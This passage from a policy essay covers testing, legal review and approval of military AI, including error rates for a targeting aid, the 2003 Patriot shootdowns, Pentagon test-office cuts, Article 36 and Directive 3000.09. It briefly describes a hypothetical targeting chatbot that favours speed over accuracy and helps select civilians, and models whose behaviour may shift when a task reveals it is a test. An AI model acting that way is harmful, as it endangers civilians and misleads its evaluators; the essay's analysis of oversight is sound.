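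Test sets can hide the problem because suppliers often collect many pictures of the object that interests the buyer. If half the vehicles in a test set are launchers, 99% of the aid's flags will be right. The supplier could truthfully advertise that figure, but an officer who relied on it over a busy motorway, where few vehicles are launchers, would trust a flag that is probably wrong.

The rates are uncertain too. Suppose testers show the aid 1,000 ordinary vehicles and it flags ten. Their best estimate of the false-alarm rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%. In the area with 100 launchers, anywhere from a third to two-thirds of the flags could therefore be right. The false-alarm rate can also change with the traffic. If the local lorries often carry long gas cylinders and the rate rises to 3%, fewer than a quarter of the flags are right.

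An official who approves the aid should therefore know both rates, the conditions in which testers measured them, and the expected share of launchers in the area where it will fly. Approval for a front line with many launchers would not justify using the aid over a motorway 200 kilometres away. Analysts need the same information in a simpler form, such as a notice that about half the boxes in their area will be wrong.

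### The Patriot losses of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system had this problem during the invasion of Iraq. Patriot classified objects in the air using rules written by engineers, rather than by learning from examples. On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot.

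A British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot crew believed that it was heading for them and fired in self-defence. The classification rules covered the many anti-radiation missiles found worldwide, and the board considered the rules too broad for the threat from Iraq. The crew had trained to recognise generic threats and had not practised spotting false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not check with the wider air-defence network. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic identification signal, probably because its own equipment had failed. The board thought that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

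The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, published its own findings in 2005. It described Patriot as largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software. That made sense for a heavy missile attack, which would leave people little time to think, but in Iraq the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If Patriot had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile on even one sortie in 10,000, it would have made about four such mistakes. The panel recommended giving operators more control, which meant changing the software, the displays and the training.

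A test with heavy friendly traffic, faulty identification equipment and a battery cut off from its network might have exposed the danger. But the panel noted that the identification system had performed poorly in many training exercises before the war, and nobody had fixed it.

### What general-purpose models add

With the launcher aid, testers at least know what counts as a trial, because each box is either right or wrong. A language model has no fixed task, and its users will keep finding new tasks for it. Testers can't list all the requests it will receive, so they can't draw a representative sample. Many requests also have several acceptable answers.

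Callahan proposes testing such models with scenarios from the field where they will be used. A tester might ask for a plan to strike a command post close to a clinic, then check whether the model suggests a smaller munition, a different angle of attack or a method without explosives. Experts still have to decide what a good answer looks like, and they may disagree. In one exercise of this kind, Scale AI and CSIS gave several language models foreign-policy crises written by experts. The models were more likely to recommend escalation when advising the United States or Britain than when advising China, Russia or India, a pattern that a single average score would have hidden.

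Frequent updates also make testing difficult, because each new version is effectively a new system to test. If a full round of tests takes three months and the supplier releases a new version every two, testers will always be reporting on an outdated model. They can quickly rerun a fixed set of questions after each update to check whether the model has become worse at familiar tasks. However, this will not reveal new faults in other tasks, and the questions lose their value if they leak into the training data.

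The army could also keep one version for longer, but it would miss improvements. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders agencies to bring in the most advanced models quickly and from several suppliers, which increases the number of versions to test. But it also requires them to ensure that no company can materially modify a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If agencies enforce that condition, testers can examine an update before users receive it.

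A model's behaviour may also depend on how someone describes the task, much as the models' advice in the foreign-policy exercise varied with the country involved. Testers should therefore describe the same military task in several ways, including in users' own wording, and avoid phrases that reveal that it is a test.

### Published good practice

The broadest published list of testing practices comes from an unofficial dialogue between American, Chinese, Indian and European experts. *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), summarises the 22 practices they agreed on after almost two years. Several address the weaknesses of the individual test stages. The experts want test data from conditions as close as possible to real operations, and test plans that state how far testers will rely on simulation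 and how they will validate it. They also recommend testing the whole system as well as its parts, and treating the way people work with the machine as part of the test design.

Test results can become out of date, so the experts also recommend a new search for hazards before a military moves a system to a new setting or when its surroundings change significantly. They regard testing as a process that continues after the system enters service. For language models, they advise testers to look at fine-tuning, training on human feedback and the outside documents that a model retrieves before it answers. They also ask states to publish parts of their testing procedures. Until states have more experience, the experts want them to follow the precautionary principle, which means using caution where the effects of a new product are unknown or disputed.

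Agreement between Chinese and American experts on such a technical subject is unusual, but the participants were academics and former officials who could not commit their governments. The practices also set no minimum number of trials and no maximum error rate, so an army could follow them and still approve the launcher aid after 30 trials.

Callahan gives much of the same advice but puts more weight on ambiguous cases, such as a convoy of pickup trucks of a kind that both civilians and irregular fighters drive. He thinks testers should present the system with thousands of such scenes, not only with typical tanks. That would expose many errors, but testers must still work out how common such scenes are before they can predict how often the system will fail in use.

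### Who tests independently

In the United States, each military service has an operational test agency that is separate from its buying offices. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), a Pentagon official, oversees the services' tests, evaluates the results and reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. Congress created the post in 1983, after scandals over the M16 rifle and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The director's office is therefore independent of the people who buy and sell a weapon, though not of the department that will use it.

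DOT&E examines only the programmes on its oversight list. Many newer programmes follow a faster route, the middle tier of acquisition, which skips some of the usual steps. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reports that the list included just 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier programmes in February 2026, although DOT&E had received $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of them. A modest software purchase like the launcher aid could easily reach users without DOT&E examining it.

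The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, has taken a leading part in a voluntary programme to test frontier models. Its deputy director did not name the companies involved (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Few outside laboratories can match the NSA's expertise and clearances, but as an intelligence agency it may also want to use the models it tests.

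### The cuts to the Pentagon's test office

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), limited the office to 30 civilian and 15 military posts. It also ended the office's contractor support, though the office could ask for some of it back after 60 days. Before the order, the office had 94 staff, 82 of them civilians, according to Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

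Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. He put the saving at more than $300 million a year. Unnamed sources in Defense News' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (2025) said the decision also came partly from concern over the office's plan to oversee tests of Golden Dome, a $175 billion missile-defence project. Global Defence Technology's *Test subject* reports that when a senator asked about this, Hegseth replied that the concerns were "not specific to Golden Dome" and blamed years of unnecessary delay.

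*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the testing office's capacity for oversight. Officers who assess individual programmes told the auditors that they now had more programmes to cover, or programmes outside their expertise. They also feared that weapons would reach troops with unrecorded shortcomings. The loss of support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre that manages the test data, disrupted access to those data for about two months. The officers' secure space for reading classified material also shrank.

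The size of the staff cut depends on the source and the date. The civilian posts in GAO's table add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026, so the office had regained some of them. A letter that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross sent to Hegseth in August 2026 (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) gives a fall from 126 posts to 30 and omits the partial recovery.

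The oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025, which GAO attributes to several factors. Dividing the programmes by the civilian posts gives about three per post before the cuts and almost four in January 2026, even with the shorter list. This is only a rough guide to workload, since some posts are administrative and the figures leave out military staff and contractors.

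A larger cut may follow. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), part of its budget request for 2027, lists $112.4 million for operational testing, down from $336.1 million enacted for 2026 and $348.7 million spent in 2025. The cut from 2026 would be two-thirds, or about $224 million, which is less than the yearly saving that Hegseth promised.

Critics replied that the savings would be short-lived. Former senior defence officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* that weapons might arrive sooner, but without an essential independent check. *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet*, a commentary from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues that faulty weapons will waste far more money than the cuts save. The unease crossed party lines. Bloomberg (2026) quotes Ken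 Calvert, the Republican chair of the House subcommittee on defence spending, as calling the decision "surprising". It also reports that the spending committees demanded a detailed plan for meeting the legal requirements on independent testing.

The department's complaint about delay should be taken seriously, since slow testing can leave soldiers with older and worse equipment. But Warren and Norcross wrote that, as of May 2026, the department had provided no analysis to justify the cuts. Without that analysis, outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay came from DOT&E and how much from faults that its tests uncovered. In December 2025, GAO recommended 13 improvements to the Pentagon's testing policies. One was to involve testers earlier, which could save time by catching faults while they are cheap to fix. According to the letter, the department had acted on none of the 13 by August 2026.

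By the end of July 2026, DOT&E had also removed its unclassified annual reports from its website. Members of Congress demanded an explanation, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has posted copies of the missing documents in an online archive (POGO, 2026).

Congress may meanwhile give the smaller office, DOT&E, more work on AI. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that would make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons and military AI work as expected in realistic conditions and against opponents who adapt. The draft would also create a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would give testers evidence from actual use. The U.S. House of Representatives'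 *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), still a bill in December 2026, had sections on DOT&E's deputy directors, the availability of its annual reports and a repository for test data.

### The test methods that NSPM-11 ordered

President Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. It gave the defence secretary (acting through the head of the NSA) and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. The methods go to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director for review, and are then published only "where appropriate". No published version had appeared by early December 2026, but the officials may have submitted the methods on time and kept them secret.

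The memorandum also calls for a plan that includes a test range for national security AI, if Congress provides the money. Nguyen and Horowitz consider such a range necessary, along with independent evaluation and standard methods, because a standard is of little use if no one can check whether a system meets it.

The memorandum's definition of robustness will be hard to turn into a test. It defines robustness as the ability to keep up a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Testers could try the launcher aid on flights over snow, towns and smoke, even if the army plans to use it only in a summer desert. They could then report how quickly performance drops and whether the aid warns the analyst. But there is no complete list of unintended conditions from which to draw 299 fair trials, so whoever writes the test methods will have to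 choose which conditions to include.

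## Legal review of new weapons and of AI that supports targeting

Test results also go to military lawyers, who must decide whether the state may lawfully use the weapon. The main rule is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare", it must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".

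Each state carries out this review itself. When the rule was negotiated, some governments wanted an international body to judge new weapons, but the proposal did not win wide support, according to Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja in *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), published by the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US military academy, West Point. They add that the experts who prepared the negotiations were already worried about "the automation of the battlefield".

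### Who reviews new weapons

More than 170 states, including Britain, Russia and China, are parties to the Protocol. The United States, Israel, India, Iran and Turkey are not, so the treaty does not bind them to Article 36. Customary law, which arises from practices that states follow and regard as law, may still require something similar. According to *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025), a paper from the Asser Institute in The Hague, there is growing agreement that custom obliges every state to make sure it can use its weapons lawfully. But many lawyers consider this duty less extensive than the one in Article 36, and Turkey does not accept that Article 36 reflects settled custom.

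The US military began reviewing new weapons in 1974, three years before governments adopted the Protocol, and still does so under Pentagon policy. The United States has joined other treaties that ban particular weapons, and it can be sure of complying only if it checks what it buys. Early review also saves money, because a design can be changed or cancelled before production starts. According to an automatic transcript of UN talks on autonomous weapons in September 2026, Ukraine's delegate said that some states outside the Protocol have effective review procedures while some parties to it have none (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

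No official register lists the states that review weapons. Over the past decade, researchers have usually counted about 20 or fewer. The true number may be higher, since a state can review weapons without announcing it. Britain, Belgium and Australia are among the few that have published an account of their procedures, but these accounts seldom include the result of a particular review. Australia has also convened expert meetings to compare national practice, but experts from only eight states attended the one in Sydney in April 2024.

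### How a review works

Article 36 does not set out a procedure, but reviewers tend to follow much the same steps. Suppose the army submits the launcher aid for review together with the missile it helps to aim.

The lawyers first need a description of the weapon and its normal expected use: who will operate it, against what, and where. They do not have to consider every possible misuse. A soldier can murder a prisoner with a rifle, but that does not make the rifle an unlawful weapon. The description is hard to write for a machine-learning program because nobody can tell from its code which vehicles it will draw a box around. The supplier may also hold much of what is known about the program's performance, and the Lieber Institute article notes that contracts and trade secrets can keep this information from the reviewers.

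A system's expected use can also change after the review. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) gives the example of Maven, which started as a tool for analysing video until operators, through experimentation, turned it into a tool for targeting. A lawyer who had approved it for video analysis would not have considered its use in targeting.

The lawyers then check for specific bans. Treaties prohibit chemical and biological weapons and lasers designed to blind, and many states have also given up anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Most of these bans concern a physical effect, so adding software to a lawful missile will rarely breach one. One exception is the 1997 mine-ban treaty, which defines an anti-personnel mine partly by its trigger, the presence, proximity or contact of a person. A drone that lands beside a path and explodes when its camera recognises a human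 figure could arguably fall under that definition.

A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if its users cannot aim it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. The bomb-carrying balloons that Japan released across the Pacific in the Second World War are a standard example. Whether the launcher aid is indiscriminate depends on its error rates, and the law does not set a maximum. The program might be right about 91% of its boxes at a front line full of launchers but only 8% over a motorway. A lawyer could hardly call it indiscriminate by nature, but could well object to strikes over the motorway that rely on the box alone.

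Reviewers have to foresee a weapon's effects in the circumstances where the army expects to use it. With a learned program they cannot do this by reasoning from the design, so they depend heavily on test evidence. To give a legal opinion, they need more than a single accuracy figure from the supplier. They need the program's error rates and some measure of how often analysts catch its mistakes.

The next rule protects combatants by forbidding weapons that cause injuries or suffering beyond what any military purpose requires, such as lances with barbed heads. Learned software in a missile changes little here, because the warhead causes the wound. The software matters more for a related rule that forbids attacks on fighters who are surrendering or are too badly wounded to fight. An autonomous weapon trained to recognise soldiers may not recognise that a soldier with raised hands is surrendering.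 Traditional reviews concentrate on rules about weapons themselves, but Goussac and Liivoja think a review of AI may also have to cover human rights law, environmental law and the rules on how armies conduct attacks.

Few weapons are unlawful in all circumstances, so a review is often most useful for the conditions it sets on a weapon's use. The lawyers might approve the launcher aid for open country in daylight, forbid its use over towns, and require radar confirmation before any strike. Such conditions matter more for AI than for an ordinary shell, because an error rate measured in one place may not hold in another. They protect people only if commanders know about them and follow them.

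Goussac and Liivoja argue that if the lawyers find the expected use unlawful, that finding should override any advice in favour of the weapon. Even if the lawyers find the use lawful, the officials who approve the system can reject it on technical, ethical or strategic grounds.

### When an update calls for a new review

Article 36 mentions study, development, acquisition and adoption, and many states take this to mean that they should review a weapon at several stages, not just shortly before it enters service. The British Ministry of Defence reviews weapons at key points in the buying process and, according to Kwik, again after any change in a system's use or capability. Australia reviews modifications of existing weapons.

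These rules are easier to apply to hardware. A longer gun barrel is visible, whereas retraining may alter millions of values inside the launcher aid and leave the screen looking exactly the same. If the aid kept learning during operations, it would change every day, and some researchers have warned that using such a system could immediately invalidate its legal review. Kwik considers this worry exaggerated, since a change in individual values does not fundamentally alter how a program behaves. An army can also freeze the program, but the aid will then adapt more slowly when the opponent changes tactics.

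A full review of every update would be impractical if the supplier releases one every two months. Whether an update needs legal review should depend on its effect rather than its size. Adding a new kind of vehicle to the target list requires a review even if the programmers changed very little, while fixing a display crash does not. Retraining on more video of the same launchers may need one. Testers could rerun the original trials and call in the lawyers if either error rate had moved outside the range that the first review assumed. This works only if the first review recorded that range.

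### Is decision support a "means or method of warfare"?

So far the lawyers have considered the launcher aid together with a missile. Whether a state must review the aid separately is disputed. The Protocol does not define "weapon", "means" or "method", and a program that draws boxes on a screen cannot injure anyone by itself.

Those who would exclude AI that supports targeting from legal review can point out that armies have long found targets with maps, binoculars, radar and card indexes, and that new binoculars do not get a legal review. They can also argue that if everything that informs a strike counted as a means of warfare, weather forecasts would need review too, and a small legal office would have no time left for actual weapons. In their view, a person still decides on each strike, and other rules already require that person to verify the target and take precautions.

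On the other hand, the aid determines which lorries the officer considers. An officer with only a few seconds to decide may in practice be approving the program's choice. Lawyers who reviewed only the missile would confirm that it flies where the crew aims it, but would not examine why the crew aimed it at a gas lorry. The term "method of warfare" may also fit better than "means". Attacking from a long machine-made list, with a brief human check of each entry, is a way of fighting, so a state could review it as a new method without calling the software a weapon.

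Kwik assumes that reviews should extend to decision support and leaves the doctrinal question open. Goussac and Liivoja prefer to avoid that question. In their Lieber Institute article, they take up a proposal by Damian Copeland, an Australian specialist in weapons law, that reviewers should look at what a system does instead of what it is called. If international law regulates one of the system's functions, the state should check that the system can perform that function lawfully. The launcher aid would qualify for review under this approach because it helps to select objects for attack, which the law of war regulates closely.

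This seems the better approach, because an unnecessary review of the aid takes some weeks of legal work, while people may die if a necessary one is skipped. It still needs a limit, since the law regulates many military activities in some way. One workable limit would be to review only programs whose output identifies a particular person or object as a possible target. That would include the launcher aid and exclude the weather forecast.

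The UN talks may also have widened the range of software that states have to review. In September 2026 the participants characterised a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. Earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated". Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) argues that the new words could cover a much looser network, in which one sensor finds the target, a separate program checks it and whichever weapon is nearest attacks. Components that are not weapons might then need an Article 36 review merely because they can feed into such a network.

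The chair of the talks told delegates on 31 August that the new phrase means the same as the old one, but Sari doubts this. Shortly before the adoption, the chair also stated for the record that the test is what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. Under that test, if the launcher aid had a setting that sent its boxes straight to an armed drone, the aid and the drone together might qualify as an autonomous weapon, even if the army always kept the setting off.

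### Lavender and Gospel

Two Israeli programs have supported targeting in Gaza. Lavender rated people as possible militants, and Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Assaad and Dorsey argue that both could, in principle, satisfy the formal criteria of an Article 36 review. They think the problem lay less in the programs' design than in how the army used them, and above all in how quickly the programs produced targets and how many they produced.

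Such a review could end in approval if the reviewer assumed careful use. A ranked list of names does no harm by itself, and an analyst who spent a day checking each name against other intelligence could use it lawfully. But the intelligence officers who spoke to *+972* described checks of about 20 seconds.

The Israeli army rejects this account. In statements in 2023 and 2024, it said that it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It calls Lavender a database and denied that it is a list of people whom soldiers may attack. The army says it requires analysts to check targets independently, which includes verifying that a target is lawful under international law and the army's own further restrictions. It says Gospel helps analysts produce targets faster by drawing recommendations from current intelligence, and that a person then checks those recommendations.

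Both accounts include a rule that a person must check the target, but they differ over what people did in practice. A lawyer who read only the written rules would have reached the same conclusion whichever account is accurate. Israel is not a party to the Protocol and has not published a legal review of either program, so outsiders cannot tell whether its lawyers examined them or, if they did, how they assumed the programs would be used.

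Assaad and Dorsey are probably right that both programs could pass review, but the fault would then lie partly with the reviewers, who are supposed to judge the normal expected use. If planners expect analysts to clear hundreds of names a day, that is the normal use, and the reviewers should ask whether anyone can verify a target at that pace. But they cannot foresee every change that a war will bring. A program reviewed in peacetime for slow, careful work may run many times faster a year later without any change to its code.

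### Repeated review and broader review

Kwik proposes that reviews continue after systems enter service. He illustrates the need with two invented cases, both involving systems that had passed extensive tests. In one, autonomous drones kill several civilians because the pattern on local clothing, seen from a certain angle, confuses the recognition program. In the other, officers write hasty questions to a chatbot that advises on targets, and their urgent wording leads it to favour speed over accuracy. Many of the targets it helps them choose turn out to be civilians.

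The drones already had this weakness and the chatbot already had this tendency when they were reviewed, but people discovered them only later. Neither system had changed since its review, so a rule that requires a new review after a modification would not apply. Kwik calls the discovery an "epistemic transformation", a change in what people know about the system. Belgium's procedure already comes close to covering this, because it requires a weapon to be evaluated again if relevant new information appears after the first review.

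Kwik would go further by making every approval provisional and having reviewers keep working after adoption. They would collect data from operations without waiting for complaints, and could restrict or withdraw an approval immediately. In the drone case, they might ban the weapon's use in regions where people wear such patterns. In the chatbot case, he thinks it would be reasonable to revoke the approval, since a program that can detect urgency may also react to other moods.

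The army would have to store every box the launcher aid drew, the analyst's response and whatever the army later learned about the object. If the records showed that the aid kept drawing boxes around gas lorries in one province, the lawyers could forbid its use there while the supplier looked for the cause. The records would also show how often tired analysts in a real war reject a wrong box, which testers cannot measure in peacetime.

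Kwik concedes that the wording of Article 36 hardly supports a duty to keep reviewing after adoption, so his scheme is a recommendation. It is also expensive, and a formal review would probably take longer than the month his two cases cover. In the meantime, commanders would have to share incident reports and adjust their own use of the system. An army may also never learn whom it has killed. In the chatbot case, a non-governmental organisation reveals the errors in a report. Where no outsider can reach the site of a strike, the army's records may contain only its own first impression that the target was a launcher.

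Another group of lawyers wants to widen the existing national weapon review instead, so that it also assesses ethical and operational risks and the degree of human control. Reviewers of the launcher aid could then ask whether analysts will have enough time for each box, and whether the unit could still find launchers if the opponent jammed the video link. A badly planned shift may kill the lorry driver even though no treaty prohibits it. A wider review would also make the argument over "means of warfare" much less important, because a state would examine risky software whatever its legal label.

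A committee that weighs ethics, cost and military benefit together may be tempted to weigh legality as well, but no benefit can justify an unlawful use. A state that adopts the broader review should therefore let the lawyers keep their veto. It would also need to include other specialists, because weapons lawyers are not trained to judge workloads or radio links. Britain has so far kept its ethical risk assessment, under JSP 936, separate from the legal review.

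Each proposal would have caught a different part of the problem alleged in Gaza. In a broader review before the war, reviewers might have asked how many names an analyst could properly check in a day. Repeated review would have shown how many names analysts were actually clearing. An army could do both, but repeated review would add more for the launcher aid, because the most important facts about it emerge only in use.

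### What the UN talks agreed

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. On 4 September 2026 their Group of Governmental Experts adopted a report containing "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether that instrument would be binding.

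The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text* (2025), said that states "should" legally review such weapons when they study, develop, acquire or adopt them. It said they should also review later changes that significantly alter how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or its expected effects. The draft encouraged states to share their review practices voluntarily. "Should" is weaker than the duty that parties to the Protocol already have, but the draft presented these measures as additional to existing obligations. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) wanted to delete the words about existing obligations so that the measures could themselves become legal rules.

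In the final week, delegates argued over whether the passage would impose Article 36 on states that had never accepted it. Ukraine thought it would not, and called weapons review "an emerging standard of international law". Britain particularly valued exchanging practice, which could build confidence in the quality of other states' reviews. It also proposed requiring a review when changes have a "material" impact, a term reviewers already know. The chair used "material" throughout his revised draft and, according to a United Nations transcript, reworded the passage on reviews to allow for differing national obligations.

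According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey said hours before the adoption that each state would conduct reviews under its existing obligations and that nothing in the report would require anyone to share source code or training data. On that interpretation, the report creates no new duty for Turkey or any other state outside the Protocol.

The last round of bargaining also removed language that reviewers could have used. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes. The final version no longer refers to design and development, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. A lawyer needs evidence about these last four properties to foresee what a weapon that uses machine learning will do. When the chair presented the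 report a week later, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he still described its safeguards as resting on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects.

The CCW's review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states had led the push for a binding protocol, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented consensus. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia said existing law is sufficient. The conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and put off choosing between a binding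 protocol and a voluntary framework until the draft is complete.

Until then, Article 36 still binds the parties to Protocol I, and other states follow their own policies or whatever customary law requires. Even a binding protocol might not cover the launcher aid, because it would apply to weapons that can attack without an operator's intervention, whereas an officer orders every strike that follows from one of the aid's boxes.

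## Who approves a system, and when approval can be waived or expires

After the engineers, testers and lawyers have reported, the decision to put most American military equipment into service belongs to the buying officials who accept the remaining risk. Some autonomous weapons also need a senior review, in which top Pentagon officials must approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding, when it becomes available for operational use. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires this review and replaced a 2012 version. It is probably the fullest set of approval rules for such weapons that any state has published.

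### Which weapons need senior review

The directive covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, individually or as a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A type of target, such as one model of tank, does not count as a group. A drone is semi-autonomous if an operator sends it to attack three launchers that an analyst has found in a valley, but autonomous if the operator sends it to attack any launcher it finds there.

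Autonomous weapons need senior review unless they have one of a few defensive or non-lethal uses. The full list of exemptions is:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only equipment as targets;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again only against equipment;
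- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

"Operator-supervised" means a person can step in and stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. The exemption for base defence makes sense when people have only seconds to react to incoming missiles. But it would probably also cover a Patriot battery guarding an airbase, and an aircraft presumably counts as equipment even with a crew inside. So the kind of weapon that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 could skip senior review today.

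Exempt weapons still need ordinary testing and legal review. The directive does not apply at all to cyber tools, mines, unguided munitions, unarmed vehicles or autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems".

The army could argue that the launcher aid is not a weapon system, so the directive does not apply to it. If the army instead treated the aid and its missile as one weapon, that weapon would be semi-autonomous, because the definition includes software that cues potential targets to an operator who then decides. Either way, analysts would get the aid without senior review. If engineers had graded its risk as Serious, the programme executive officer would be the most senior person to sign the file. Commanders could not later connect the aid directly to an armed drone without specific approval, because the combination would select and attack targets by itself.

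The service that wants the weapon also makes the first judgement on whether it is exempt. A working group of Pentagon officials can advise the service, but only on request. The directive calls for a written record of each exemption, before formal development and again before fielding.

### Who signs, and what they check

Before formal development, the weapon needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the second-highest-ranking US military officer. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research under secretary. All three officials must approve at each stage. The working group that supports them includes lawyers, testers and AI specialists, but everyone in it must be a federal employee or a serving member of the military.

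| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force | Demonstrations show that the controls, tactics and training allow this in practice |
| Limits of time and place | The design keeps attacks within the commander's intentions, or makes the weapon stop or ask for instructions | No separate check |
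| Risk to people and objects that are not targets | The design and the planned use account for it | No separate check |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed performance and shown that programmers can correct unwanted behaviour quickly |
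| Operators | No separate check | Training is adequate, and the controls are clear |
| The department's AI principles | Plans exist for following them | The planned use is consistent with them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a review |

None of these checks sets a numerical threshold. The tests must be good enough for the "potential consequences of an unintended engagement", and failures must be rare enough to be "acceptable" while the weapon still does its job. The directive states that acceptable risk does not mean the lowest possible risk, achieved by never engaging a target. That is reasonable, but it leaves the three officials to decide what is acceptable in each case. One group could approve a weapon after 29 trials without a failure while another insisted on 2,995, and both would have followed the directive. The research under secretary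 is supposed to oversee work towards minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

The human-judgement check is also less strict than it may seem. The Arms Control Association notes that the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never been clearly defined. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the annual US defence authorisation act, cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service. According to Sayler, a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. A drone that hunts launchers on its own could therefore pass, provided its commander had good reason to send it to that place at that time.

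The two-stage review suits weapons that the Pentagon develops itself over several years. If the army buys a finished drone from a company, the officials may see it only once, just before fielding, when the design is expensive to change. The directive counts the operational use of prototypes as fielding, which closes one gap. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count, so a service could try to postpone the review by calling its first combat flights an experiment.

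### The waiver for urgent military need

Any of the four officials involved in the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive them "in cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define urgency, set a maximum length for the waiver or require conditions on the weapon's use. The service must still test the weapon and obtain a legal review under separate paragraphs, but the senior officials no longer have to verify that it has done either.

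Suppose the opponent starts moving its launchers every ten minutes, too fast for the analyst and the officer to keep up. The army asks to connect the aid to armed drones that attack any launcher they find. With a waiver, the drones could be flying within days. A careful deputy secretary would limit them to certain units and a thinly populated area, and would set an end date for the waiver, but the directive requires none of these limits. Congress now applies some outside pressure by requiring the Pentagon to notify its defence committees of each waiver and how long it should last.

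The department had not published a count of senior reviews, refusals or waivers by early December 2026. The defence committees are due to receive annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. Outsiders would find even a published total hard to interpret, because a low number of reviews could mean that the United States has few autonomous weapons, that the exemptions cover most of them, or that the services tend to describe their weapons as semi-autonomous. The records of exempted weapons would help to distinguish between these explanations.

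### What NSPM-11 changed

The president's memorandum of 5 June 2026 set four aims for AI in national security, which the White House calls adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Agencies should bring in AI faster, adapt commercial and open-source products, make sure the systems are reliable and controllable, and hold commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting citizens' rights. The memorandum also replaced National Security Memorandum 25, under which agencies followed a list of banned uses and minimum practices. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from governance to speed.

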